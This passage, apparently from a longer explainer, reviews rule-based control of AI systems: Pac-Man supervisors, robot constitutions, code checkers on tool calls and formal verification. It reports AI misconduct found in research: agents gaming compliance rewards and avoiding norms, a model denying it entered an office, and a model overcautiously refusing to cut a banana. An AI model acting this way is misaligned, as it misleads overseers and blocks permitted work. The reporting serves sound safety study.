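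On every turn, the supervisor receives the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, along with the available moves. For each move that could end in the same square as a scared ghost, it generates a statement such as "moving north counts as eating a ghost". A program for defeasible deontic logic then derives that moving north is forbidden. The supervisor removes the forbidden moves, and the controller picks the remaining move with the highest expected score.

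The researchers ran 1,000 games with each set of rules:

| Rules | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| Eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.04 |
| Eat no blue ghosts | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0.79 (all orange) |
| Eat no ghosts and no power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |
| Eat no ghosts and keep out of the areas around power pellets | 0% | −175 | 0 |

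The vegan rule cut the number of ghosts eaten by about 98% and hardly changed how often Pac-Man won. Most of the lost points were points for eating ghosts.

In nearly all the remaining cases, the supervisor's log shows Pac-Man in a corridor with a scared ghost on each side. Standing still was also forbidden, because a ghost might move onto Pac-Man, which counts as Pac-Man eating the ghost. Neufeld and colleagues prove that the vegan rule forbids every action in only two situations: this one and a dead end with a scared ghost at the exit.

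When every move is forbidden, the supervisor looks for the lesser evil. It tries out each move and calculates

score = rules applied − rules defeated,

then passes the moves with the highest score to the controller. The method counts rules without weighing them, so injuring a person and scratching a wall would be equally bad if each broke one rule. It is also slow at the worst moment. An ordinary check took 1.1 milliseconds on average, but a search for the lesser evil took 45.6, because the program has to repeat its reasoning for every move.

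The supervisor can also approve a move that turns out to be wrong. In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, an earlier paper by the same team, Pac-Man and a blue ghost entered a power pellet's square at the same moment. The ghost became scared only after the supervisor had checked the move, and Pac-Man ate it. The researchers added a rule to keep Pac-Man away from such squares when a ghost is near, and Pac-Man ate no blue ghosts in the next 100 games. It had eaten only one in the previous 100, so this is weak evidence that the rule helped.

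The supervisor is easier to change than a shield because people can edit its rules without recomputing anything. It can also handle duties that apply after a rule is broken. When the researchers added the rule "if Pac-Man eats a ghost, it must do so standing still", the supervisor's only recommendation to a trapped Pac-Man was to stop. The reasoning program can also be replaced, and *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) describes a version built on a different kind of logic. But the supervisor checks only one move at a time, so it lets Pac-Man walk into the corridor where the ghosts will trap it.

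### Filtering afterwards or training with the rules

The fourth row of the table shows another weakness. Pac-Man can win without eating any power pellets, yet it lost 86% of its games under that rule. The controller had learned to play without the rule, so it kept trying to go through the forbidden squares. When the supervisor removed its highest-ranked move, the next best was sometimes to stand still, and Pac-Man then waited until something changed or a ghost ate it. The rule also created more places where ghosts could trap it.

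The alternative is to include the rules in training. Neufeld had the supervisor monitor the learner instead of restricting its actions, and penalised the learner whenever the supervisor could prove an action was forbidden. In a simplified Pac-Man game, this produced the vegan behaviour regardless of the size of the penalty.

In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) trained neural networks with a penalty for each violation. The agents ate about 3.7 ghosts per game without penalties and between 0.005 and 0.009 with them, and the penalized agents won about 90% of their games. The supervised controller ate more ghosts, 0.04 per game, even though its maze was larger and made them easier to avoid. But it had trained on only 250 games, while the newer agents had trained for millions of steps, so the comparison is better evidence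 about the whole systems than about penalties versus filters.

The supervisor let Pac-Man break the vegan rule only when every move was forbidden, but a trained agent may eat a ghost when it could easily have turned away, and nothing in the system would stop it. A trained agent's win rate can also depend on the learning algorithm. When the researchers combined the vegan rule with a conflicting, higher-ranked duty to eat a ghost early in the game, agents trained with one algorithm won 82% of their games and those trained with another won 18%.

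Training makes it expensive to change a rule as well. In this larger test the size of the penalty did matter, so the researchers tried 100 settings for each set of rules and trained five agents per setting. The longest training runs took about five hours each on one processor core, so a search with runs of that length would take

100 × 5 × 5 = 2,500 hours

of computing on a single core. With a supervisor, somebody edits a line of text.

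The two methods work well together in principle. An agent trained with the rules should seldom propose a forbidden move, and a filter can catch most of those it still proposes. Neufeld and colleagues suggest such a combination after seeing Pac-Man get stuck.

### Obeying the wording and missing the purpose

A learning agent rewarded for obeying rules may earn those rewards in ways nobody wanted. One earlier method rewarded agents at each step for complying with a norm. Agents also counted as complying when the norm didn't apply, so they could collect more reward by making the task last longer. Neufeld and colleagues avoid this by punishing violations instead of rewarding compliance.

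Punishment can also fail when rules are strictly ranked. If avoiding collisions ranks above everything else, a self-driving car does best by ignoring its passenger and staying in the garage, where the risk is zero. The researchers therefore let a large improvement on a less important rule outweigh a tiny loss on a more important one.

Alcaraz's thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), studies norm avoidance, a subtler problem that he compares to reward hacking, where a program earns its reward without doing what the reward was for. He treats Pinocchio as a learner that will do anything for a reward and Jiminy Cricket as its conscience. In his system, π-NoCCHIO, advisors represent people with a stake in the machine's behaviour, such as its user, its manufacturer and the police. The advisors argue about whether a norm applies in the present situation, a logic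 program decides, and the learner trains on the decision. A separate algorithm extracts the arguments from data, so people don't have to write every exception by hand.

Exceptions also make norm avoidance possible. The tea robot must not bring a hot drink within half a metre of a person who is walking. A robot that had learned to deliver quickly might discover that people stop when it drives straight at them. Once the person stopped, the rule would no longer apply, and the robot could squeeze past. A filter would not prevent this, because the robot breaks no rule at the moment of the check.

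The Pac-Man experiments contain a possible case. In one version, the supervisor allowed Pac-Man to eat any number of ghosts once it had broken the vegan rule. Pac-Man ate 97 ghosts in 1,000 games, breaking the rule 55 times and eating the other 42 with permission. Under the plain rule, it ate about 43, all of them violations. Neufeld and colleagues think that the extra rewards taught the controller to get into situations where eating a ghost was unavoidable. That is plausible, but the rise from 43 violations to 55 could also be chance.

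Alcaraz tested π-NoCCHIO in simple simulated taxi worlds, with norms such as bans on speeding and on stopping in the road, and leaves complex environments and formal guarantees to future work. His thesis defines norm avoidance and offers a way to reduce it. The definition has to be narrow because a machine often has good reasons to make a rule stop applying. For example, a ban on entering a resident's room without permission is meant to make a care robot ask her, even though asking can lift the ban. His test cases therefore vary whether the agent or an outside event cancels the norm, whether the agent can reach its goal while fully complying, and whether it had another goal that would have led it to cancel the norm anyway.

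The simplest fix for the tea robot is to make the rule cover everyone in the corridor, whether or not they are walking. The robot would then gain nothing by making the man stop, but it would also have to wait whenever someone stood there chatting.

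## Rules for machines run by language models

A person carrying the tea would walk past two residents chatting but wait for somebody unsteady on their feet, without needing a rule for either case. A language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce fitting replies, can often make the same distinction. Its designers could tell it to "keep hot drinks away from anyone who might bump into you" without specifying a distance or listing the ways people move.

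In 2009, roboticists said they could not build Asimov's laws into a robot because the laws "are in English – how the heck do you program that?" *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) cites this remark and points out that designers can now write such laws directly into a model's prompt, the text it receives before it responds. General-purpose models have also begun to control robots. *LEASH* (2026) describes growing interest in this since the release of GPT-6 Astra, although the robots are still slow, expensive to run and not very dexterous.

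The drawback is that a language model may not follow a rule in its prompt. Arkin's ethical governor executes its rules as code, so it withholds force every time a prohibition applies. A rule in a prompt is only one of many influences on a model's output, and the model may give it too little weight or interpret it differently from one conversation to the next. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) put an airline's rules into the prompts of two models that handled simulated customers, then counted the tasks in which a model broke a rule that ordinary code could have checked. GPT-4o did so in 52% of tasks and the newer GPT-5 in 20%, which suggests that better models follow rules more often but still not every time.

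### Robot constitutions

Sermanet and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, call a list of rules in ordinary language a robot constitution. They generated most of theirs from imagined accidents:

1. They took an ordinary photo of a home or office.
2. A model that handles both images and text suggested a change that would make the scene risky, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw. An image generator made the change.
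3. The first model invented several situations for the new picture, with good and bad instructions for each, and wrote rules against the bad ones. One rule was "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".
4. A merging program went through the rules and kept a new one only if the constitution did not already cover it and it caused no ethical conflict.
5. A model then looked for a case in which obeying a rule would be wrong, and amended the rule to fit. Asimov's First Law, for example, would stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, so the model added wording about minimising harm.

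The last step resembles the SLEEC method's search for exceptions, except that a model does the work of the carers and lawyers. The researchers want people to review the result before any robot uses it. That may be unrealistic for their longest constitutions, which are about 300,000 characters, roughly the length of a short novel.

To measure agreement with people, the team built a set of questions called the ASIMOV benchmark. In one question, a school custodian has just mopped a hallway, and the instruction is to leave without putting up warning signs. People judged whether such instructions were undesirable, giving 1,140 labels in all. The researchers then asked a model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, whether each instruction broke the constitution, or simply whether it was undesirable if there was no constitution. The score is the share of answers that match the human ones, so guessing gets about 50%:

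| Constitution | Length in characters | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% |
| 32 generated rules | 2,990 | 79.1% |
| The same 32 rules after ten rounds of amendment | 66,803 | 85.7% |
| 128 generated rules after ten rounds of amendment | 297,982 | 87.7% |
| Two lines entitled "Good Person", amended once | 929 | 88.8% |

The paper's headline average of 84.3% is lower than the 87.7% here because it includes a test in which the researchers told the model to reverse its judgments of good and bad.

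The rules made surprisingly little difference. The longest constitution added about four points, and some generated ones did worse than no rules. The four-point gain may be overstated, because the model without a constitution answered a vaguer question. The researchers also compared 339 constitutions on the same benchmark, so the best scores are probably partly due to luck. The success of the two-line text suggests that most of the judgment came from the model's training rather than the rules.

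Sermanet and colleagues give other reasons for having a constitution. People can read and change it, weaker models get the same standards as stronger ones, and a model can cite the entry behind a refusal. In a live demonstration over video, a model refused to use a knife on somebody's hand and cited an entry about not harming living things. It also refused to cut a banana, because another entry told it to avoid cutting fragile items. "Fragile" has the open texture that Hart found in "vehicle". A language model can apply such a word without a definition, but its designers may not find out what it treats as fragile until it refuses a harmless task.

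### From judging an instruction to moving a robot

A model that recognises a bad instruction may still do the wrong thing when it controls a machine. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, which tests more of the steps between recognition and action. On its text questions, which draw on hospital injury reports, three leading models picked the most likely injury 92.3% of the time on average.

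The models did much worse with pictures. The researchers gave each model a physical limit, such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg", along with an image of several objects, and asked it to point to those it could safely handle. The models pointed to at least one forbidden object in between 38.6% and 75% of cases, even though the researchers kept only the clearer images, in which at least 80% of the human raters agreed that there was a forbidden object. The limit is clear, but the model has to estimate weight from an image, so the difficulty again lies in the predicate.

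Jindal and colleagues reduced violations by training a model to list every object in the picture and mark each as allowed or forbidden before answering. After only 200 training examples, it had the lowest violation rate of all the models they compared. This procedure is close to a rule-based controller written out in words, because the model decides which predicates hold before it chooses an action.

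These scores are for models from 2025, and newer models do better. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* claims significant gains in following safety instructions. In July 2026, Google DeepMind added a benchmark called ASIMOV-Agentic. According to the news site Forkast, it measures whether a model refuses unsafe operations and asks a person for help when uncertain. *ARC* (2026) objects that such tests don't establish what a particular robot is authorised to do at a particular site. For example, a high score would not establish whether the tea robot may enter room 12.

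Language models still behave worse when they control a robot than when they respond to a situation in text. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested the five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when the situations were described in text, but often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs, and Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 runs although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so these rates do not show how often robots would fail in everyday use. Still, the results show that a model's good answers in text are weak evidence of how it will behave when controlling a robot, and that an inspector should rely on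 recorded movements rather than the model's own account.

### Checking each action with ordinary code

Designers can instead let the model propose actions and have an ordinary program check them against exact rules, as in Arkin's governor and the shields around learned controllers. This works because a language model acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to other software, such as "cancel ticket 512". The program can read each request and block it before the other software carries it out.

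Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, offer a small language for writing such rules. Each rule names a trigger, a condition to check and a response. One of their examples covers an agent that can send money:

- Trigger: the agent is about to make a transfer.
- Check: the recipient is not a family member.
- Response: ask the user to confirm.

Other possible responses are to stop, to carry out a preset action or to have the model reconsider. Having the model reconsider gives no guarantee, because the model still makes the decision.

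Wang and colleagues tested the system on a robot that does household tasks. One rule lets the robot pour liquid only onto items on an approved list, so it can water a houseplant but can't pour water on a laptop. Without rules, the robot completed up to 79% of the hazardous tasks, depending on the type of hazard. With the rules, it completed none, but its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

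The zero is weak evidence of how well the rules would handle unfamiliar hazards, because the researchers wrote them from descriptions of the same hazards used in the test. In a better test, a language model, OpenAI's o1, wrote the rules from a few examples. Those rules caught only 71% of the hazardous robot tasks.

The rules in Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, cover customer service for a shop, an airline and a phone company. They are written in Lean, a language in which a computer can also check proofs. The program decides as follows:

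allow ⇔ (some permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no ban applies) ∧ (no check fails for lack of data).

Under the last condition, a missing or garbled fact blocks the action, whereas Arkin's governor could allow a strike on a hospital that was missing from its data. The program also keeps a history, so a rule can require an agent to look up an order before changing it, or allow only one change.

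Sankar and colleagues tested five fairly small language models with simulated customers. The models carried out at least 33 forbidden operations without the checker and none with it. The checker stopped 1,702 calls, of which 338 would have changed something without the customer's confirmation and 268 involved an order or other record that the customer did not own.

Hong and colleagues added similar checks to three kinds of agent. In all three studies, the checks removed every violation of the rules they covered in the following tests, but they affected the agents' work differently:

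| Study and task | Tasks with a violation when unchecked | Tasks completed, unchecked | Tasks completed, checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Hong and colleagues, airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Hong and colleagues, in-car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Hong and colleagues, medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| Sankar and colleagues, customer service, five models | 2% | 72.7% | 70.9% |
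| Wang and colleagues, household robot | 0% to 79%, by hazard | 58.6% | 54.3% |

The violation rates are not comparable across studies. Sankar and colleagues counted only forbidden calls that changed something. Hong and colleagues also counted a task as a violation if the agent could not supply a fact that the check needed, such as the customer's ID.

The effect on completed tasks probably depends on what happens after a refusal. Hong and colleagues return an error message that explains which rule the agent broke. They found that agents often used it to try a permitted alternative. In the study by Sankar and colleagues, a bare refusal cut the share of tasks completed to 68.9%, and an explanation brought it back to 70.9%. That difference could be due to chance, but agents given an explanation also repeated blocked calls less often. A robot that has to stop halfway through a task has fewer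 ways to recover.

### How much of a policy can be exact

A checker can enforce only rules that someone has stated exactly. Hong and colleagues examined 126 requirements for their three agents and found that code could enforce 93 of them, or 74%. All but five of the 93 needed only simple checks, such as comparing the name on a ticket with the customer's. Code could enforce 42 of 51 requirements for the airline agent and 17 of 18 for the in-car assistant, but only 34 of 57 for the medical records agent. The medical figure is the least reliable because those requirements came from language models rather than a hospital.

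Four kinds of requirements were hard to write as exact rules: those about tone, such as staying neutral; those that forbid the agent to make things up; those that prescribe an order for a conversation; and those that need common sense. For instance, the airline's agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. A programmer could block compensation until the customer types the word "compensation", but then a customer who asks for "something for my trouble" would get nothing.

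*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Code can check a daily limit on transfers or a rule that an agent sends nothing after the user withdraws access, but it cannot check exactly whether an email contains personal information, because someone or something has to interpret the text and may get it wrong. Consent also has to be interpreted. Sankar and colleagues prove that no call that needs a confirmation gets past their checker without a confirmation on record, but the proof does not cover the step that turns a customer's words into that record.

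These shares apply to agents with narrow jobs. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 safety and security benchmarks for agents and found that 61% stated no requirements. Only five had checkable rules that applied across tasks, and all were for agents with a narrow job. Nobody had written such rules for a general assistant that can browse the web and edit files.

Someone also has to translate the written policy into a form that software can apply. Sankar and colleagues had a language model draft their 45 rules, then corrected them by hand. *NOMOS* (2026) compiles written policies into tables of data instead of code, so that software can check the result without using a language model.

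### A refund agent with five operations

The form of the tool calls matters as much as the rules. Imagine a shop whose refund agent can do only five things, each of which takes an order number:

1. look up the order
2. show the customer the refund terms
3. display a "confirm" button
4. refund the order
5. pass the order to a member of staff

The refund operation always returns the purchase price to the original card, so the model cannot choose an amount or an account. This removes a source of error. Sankar and colleagues used a program to search for corrections to blocked calls, and 64 of the 88 it found simply sent a refund to the original payment method.

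If a customer has three orders, the agent has 5 × 3 = 15 possible calls. The checker allows a refund only if all four of these conditions hold: the order belongs to the customer, it arrived within the past 30 days, nobody has refunded it already, and the customer has pressed "confirm". The conditions can be true or false in 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and a tester can try them all in an afternoon. The model still interprets what the customer types, but if it misunderstands, the worst it can do is offer a refund that the customer does not confirm or send an order to staff unnecessarily.

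The shop has made a small closed environment inside its computer system. However the model reasons about the customer, the set of actions it can take stays the same size.

Suppose the shop adds a sixth operation, "send the customer a message", and lets the model write the text. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000²⁰ = 10⁸⁰ possible strings of 20 words. That many would be manageable if a simple test could sort them, as it can for amounts of money, but no database records whether "we'll see you right" promises a refund. Such a promise can be expensive. Hong and colleagues cite Air Canada, which had to pay a customer its chatbot had misled. The shop could have the model choose from prepared messages, which makes the conversation stiffer but keeps the list of possible messages finite.

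A seventh operation, "run a program", would be worse. The model could write a program that refunds every order in the database, and the checker would register only one permitted call, "run". To catch this, the checker would have to determine what the program does, and no method can do that for every program. Searching the program's text for dangerous commands catches the obvious cases but can miss others, because a program can delete a file in many ways. Sankar and colleagues' checker blocks such general commands because it cannot determine their effects. A shop could also run the program in a sealed-off part of the system that can reach only the five original operations, so that the checker could test the program's calls to them.

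Hong and colleagues measured the effect of a narrower interface in their medical records test. An agent with two general commands, one to fetch data and one to send it, broke rules in 39% of 300 tasks. When they replaced the two commands with eight specific ones, without enforcing the rules, the agent broke rules in 23% of tasks. Its task completion rate fell from 64% to 59%, but rose to 67% when they also enforced the rules.

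A narrow interface offers less protection when the model controls a robot. "Pour the mug onto the plant" is as simple a command as "refund order 4417", but the shop's database records who owns the order, whereas the robot's software has to identify the plant from camera images. If the software labels a laptop as a plant, the checker approves pouring the mug onto the laptop.

### Firm rules or judgment

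A company that trains a general-purpose model cannot limit it to five operations, so it has to decide how far to rely on rules. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which is used in training Claude models, Anthropic generally prefers good judgment applied in context to clear rules and decision procedures, because rules cannot cover every situation and can do harm where they no longer serve their purpose. Anthropic also worries about side effects of training on rules. For example, a model trained to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't help the person, might learn that protecting itself matters more than the person does.

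Anthropic prefers firm rules when mistakes would be so severe that predictability matters most, or when the model's judgment may not be reliable enough. It therefore keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions, including one on helping anyone build weapons capable of mass casualties. The legal scholar Yuval Shany observes that many parts of Claude's constitution offer broad principles rather than clear-cut rules, though he also finds much concrete guidance in it (University of Oxford, *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*).

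For agents that work for businesses, Hong and colleagues argue instead that leaving a rule to a model's judgment when code could enforce it creates avoidable risk for little benefit. A company that could lose its patient database in a single incident needs to know whether an action is impossible, not just that the agent usually avoids it. On this view, a firm rule can make sense even when a single violation would do little harm. An airline should check in code that nobody gets a refund for a flight they have already taken, because the check takes almost no effort.

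The two positions conflict less than they seem to, since an airline can put a checker around a model that Anthropic has trained to use judgment. A "firm rule" also means something different in each. Anthropic's absolute prohibitions are text that shapes a model through training, so the model could in principle break one, whereas a checker can stop a tool call from running regardless of what the model has learned.

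They do conflict when an exact rule gives a bad result. Suppose a passenger falls seriously ill mid-journey and asks for a refund on the flight home. The airline's policy forbids the agent to help once the passenger has flown any part of the trip. A model with good judgment might recognise this as an exception, but a checker would refuse. Hong and colleagues have the better case where money is concerned, because the conditions are in the records and a person is available to decide. The model can write up the passenger's circumstances for a member of staff, who can approve the refund. The passenger has to wait for an answer, which matters little for a refund but would matter a great deal for a request to call an ambulance.

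## Proving and testing that the rules are obeyed

A tester can try all 16 combinations of facts that decide whether the shop's agent may refund an order, but cannot try every position of a robot in a room, because there are infinitely many. Engineers who want to prove that such a robot obeys its rules have to replace the room with a simplified model that has finitely many states, and the proof then applies to that model.

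### The rescue experiment on a grid

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rewrote the consequence engine of Winfield's robot, which had kept other robots out of a virtual hole, so that a model checker could check it. They reduced the arena to a 5 by 5 grid with the hole in the centre. The robot and two simulated humans start in a column along one side. At each step the robot can move to any square, and each human has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

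The engine uses the predicted outcomes to select the moves least harmful to humans and then, among those, the moves least harmful to the robot. The robot picks the remaining move that takes it closest to its goal.

The researchers tried to prove three statements about this program:

1. The robot always reaches its goal. They proved this.
2. No human ever falls into the hole. They could not prove this, because it is false. Sometimes the hole lies between the robot and a human, and the robot cannot get there without falling in.
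3. A human does not fall if the robot believes that they are in danger and that it has a safe path to them. They proved a version of this for each human.

If B means "the robot believes that", the third statement for human 1 is

G((B danger ∧ B path) → G ¬B hole).

In words, whenever the robot believes that human 1 is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it never afterwards believes that human 1 is in the hole.

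The printed formula closes its first bracket too early, so it applies only if the robot believes both things at every moment from the start. That never happens, because the robot cannot tell that anybody is in danger until the humans have moved. The printed formula would therefore be true of any robot in this grid, even one that never rescued anybody. The paper's explanation of a similar formula makes the intended meaning clear, so this is probably a slip in the notation.

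The researchers also calculated how often each human falls. Human 1 never falls, while human 2 falls with probability 0.71875, or 23 times in 32, although the third statement is true of both. The robot's first move always takes it to the far corner, the closest it can safely get to its goal. When both humans then head for the hole together, the hole lies between the robot and human 2, so the robot has no safe path and the guarantee doesn't apply.

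These probabilities describe the grid and not the original robots, which could not cross their arena in a single move.

### What the guarantee depends on

The formula has beliefs on both sides of the arrow, so it can hold even if human 1 falls. This happens if the robot fails to notice the danger, which makes the condition false, or fails to notice the fall. This made no difference in the grid, because the simulation supplied the robot's beliefs, but a real robot gets them from sensors. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) adds that a verified program can act unsafely when an action has a different effect from the one in the model.

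The researchers then checked the engine without the grid. They gave it four unnamed actions, each of which could have any selection of four predicted outcomes: the human or the robot in the hole, and the human or the robot in a collision. That makes 2⁴ = 16 possibilities for each action and

16⁴ = 65,536

for all four. In every case, if the engine chose an action that it expected to leave a human in the hole, it expected the same of all the others.

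This result is more general because it holds for any building and any set of predictions, but it covers only one choice at a time. The engine approved the robot's first move to the far corner because the move itself harmed nobody, but it put human 2 out of reach.

In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues later verified the ethical reasoning of a controller that they also ran on real robots. They accept that nobody can show that a machine will always do the right thing in an unpredictable world, and aim instead to show that it acts for the right reasons. The proof that ETHAN's aircraft follows its ranking likewise can't show that the aircraft will always do the right thing.

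### How the number of states grows

The grid had to be small because each new object multiplies the number of states. If each of *a* objects can be in *m* states, together they can be in mᵃ. *Handling state space explosion in verification of component-based systems* (2017), a review of the problem, warns that this growth can exceed a computer's memory. Counting positions alone gives:

| Model | Calculation | Combinations |
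|---|---|---|
| Robot alone on the 5 by 5 grid | 25 | 25 |
| Robot and two humans | 25³ | 15,625 |
| Robot and four humans | 25⁵ | 9,765,625 |
| Robot and two humans on a 10 by 10 grid | 100³ | 1,000,000 |
| Robot and two humans in the original arena, in squares of 1 cm | 39,600³ | About 62 trillion |

Every yes-or-no fact, such as "the drink is hot", doubles the number of possible states, so ten of them multiply it by 1,024. Directions and speeds would multiply it further. Many combinations can never occur, and some checkers handle large groups of states as a single formula, so the work is often less than it would be if every state were checked separately. Even so, checking a care home centimetre by centimetre is impractical.

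### Proving only the part that decides

Engineers can avoid most of this growth by proving facts about the component that makes the decisions and testing everything around it. Nuclear sites suit this approach because operations there are highly constrained and designers can often state the safety rules exactly. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built a prototype on a four-wheeled inspection robot. Unverified navigation software plans the route and drives. A separate safety agent has a single rule, to stop the robot when an obstacle is within 5 centimetres. A small program between them passes on the driving commands until the agent requests a stop, then sends a speed of zero.

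The researchers used a model checker to prove that whenever the agent believes it is too close to an obstacle, it eventually believes it has stopped. They then wrote the logic of the small program in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker, and proved that a stop request always overrides a driving command.

The written requirement was to stop "immediately", but the model checker cannot express time limits. At half a metre per second, the robot covers 5 centimetres in a tenth of a second, so a guarantee that it "eventually" stops is far too weak. The agent's code also records "stopped" as soon as it has sent the command, without measuring the robot's speed, so the property would hold even if the brakes failed.

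Testing had to cover these gaps. In a simulated waste store, the navigation software often took the robot too close to walls and objects. Even after the researchers adjusted the software's settings, the agent had to step in several times. In the laboratory, the robot stopped every time they moved an obstacle into its way. They point out that a robot stopped next to a hazard is not necessarily safe.

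The prototype's navigation software and safety agent share a laser scanner and a computer, so one fault could disable both. For the same inspection task, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) say in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* that the two systems must be physically separate, with enough duplication that one failure doesn't disable everything. *Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes a similar division for laboratories run by AI, with the critical safety logic in small components that engineers can verify.

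To combine proofs and tests, engineers can give each component an assumption and a guarantee. For the tea robot, these might be:

- Vision: if the corridor lights are on, it reports everybody within two metres.
- Rules: if vision reports everybody, the controller orders a stop in time.
- Brakes: if the floor is dry, the wheels stop within 20 centimetres of the order.

Each component's guarantee has to satisfy the next one's assumption. If tests show that the vision system detects people only 99% of the time, the proof about the rules is still correct, but the robot as a whole no longer has a guarantee. Farrell and colleagues say it is still an open question how to combine results with different levels of confidence.

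### What simulations, trials and monitoring add

In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2016), Webster, Western and colleagues used three methods to check a task in which a robot hands a table leg to a person and should let go only if the person's gaze, hand position and grip are right. A model checker can examine every state of a simple model of the task. A simulator runs the robot's real code with more realistic physics, but samples only some of the possible situations. Experiments use real people, but time, cost and safety limit how many can be run.

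When the methods disagreed, the researchers looked for mistakes in the models or the requirements and corrected them until the results matched. This is a good way to find errors in a proof's assumptions, but it will miss an error that all the methods share, such as the assumption that people always take the leg with the same hand.

Even a crude simulation can be useful. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) cites a study in which a low-fidelity simulation could reproduce all but one of the 33 software faults that had appeared in a robot's field test. Because the faults were already known, the study doesn't show how many the simulation would have found by itself. Simulation can also miss problems. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot arm for catching space debris whose physical tests exposed gaps in requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation.

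A run of successful trials limits the likely failure rate but doesn't prove it is zero. If a robot makes *n* independent deliveries without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about

3 ÷ n.

After 300 perfect deliveries, the true failure rate could still be 1%. The care home would need about three million perfect deliveries to show that the rate is below one in a million. By the same formula, the rehabilitation robot's rule software, which gave 750 correct results, could still have an error rate of up to 0.4% on inputs of the same kind.

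Monitoring continues after the robot starts work, so it can catch changes that nobody modelled, such as a broken corridor light. It can also help investigators after an accident. Bremner and colleagues' robot controller includes a recorder that logs the information behind each ethical decision. With such a log, an investigator could compare the tea robot's belief "no person in the corridor" with the camera image and see why the robot scalded the man using the walking frame.

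Engineers rely mostly on the less formal methods. In *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025), a small survey of practitioners, 30% of respondents used testing to check their models and 24% used simulation. Automated analysis of models was the least common way to check autonomous functions, at 3%.

### Are rules easier to predict and inspect?

Supporters of rule-based control often say that it makes machines more predictable and easier to inspect than learning does, but they rarely argue for this in detail. They also assume that designers have turned their values into a procedure that works. If the procedure gives the right answer only half the time, knowing the values behind it does little to help people predict what the machine will do. Even a good procedure may have too many steps for a person to follow.

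Predicting the machine's behaviour also requires knowing its beliefs. The hot-drink rule lets the care home's manager predict only what the robot will do if it believes somebody is walking nearby.

Luckcuck suggests that rules should be easier to inspect because their statements are explicit and based in logic. That helps an expert with a model checker. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested whether people can check rules by reading them. Their 62 participants, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, each saw 30 sets of rules for a team playing capture the flag on a grid. For each set, they had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, whether some would lose, or whether no plan could obey them.

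The participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the rule sets in the study were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. The participants tended to approve the rules, and they were usually wrong about rules that allowed the team to lose, which are the ones an inspector most needs to catch. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better but tended to be overconfident. Translating the formulas into indented English or a decision tree made no significant difference.

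Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that claimed such rules were interpretable, and found that none had tested this on anyone but the authors. Their experiment is strong evidence against the assumption that anybody can check a rule set by reading it. It doesn't show that learned controllers are easier to check, because nobody in the study tried to check one. The task was also harder than reading a rule about hot drinks, since people had to consider every plan the rules permitted.

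The people who write the formulas make mistakes too. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), which studies misunderstandings of temporal logic, points out that software has no safeguard against an author who misunderstands a property. It checks only what the author wrote. The misplaced bracket in the rescue formula shows how easily such a mistake could happen. A good precaution is to have the checker confirm that the rule's condition can occur, and to test it on a robot deliberately designed to break the rule, which should fail the check.

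Some learned controllers can be verified. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) describes a controller in which a small trained module makes all the safety-critical decisions. For a four-legged robot outdoors, the module's safety input is only three numbers, two for position and one for heading. The aim is to prove the module safe for most of these inputs and have a shield cover the rest. A module this small may well be easier to verify than 200 traffic rules with exceptions, so ease of verification depends on a component's size and number of inputs as well as on whether people wrote it.

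One practical advantage of explicit rules is that an inspector can question the machine before it acts. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, outline a rover for a nuclear waste store. An inspector could ask why the rover can't go to a certain point. The rover would run its decision process without moving and reply that its map shows the point is too close to a storage drum. The inspector learns both the rule and the belief behind the refusal, and can check the map. The rover was a worked example rather than a finished machine.

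### What counts as evidence in 2026

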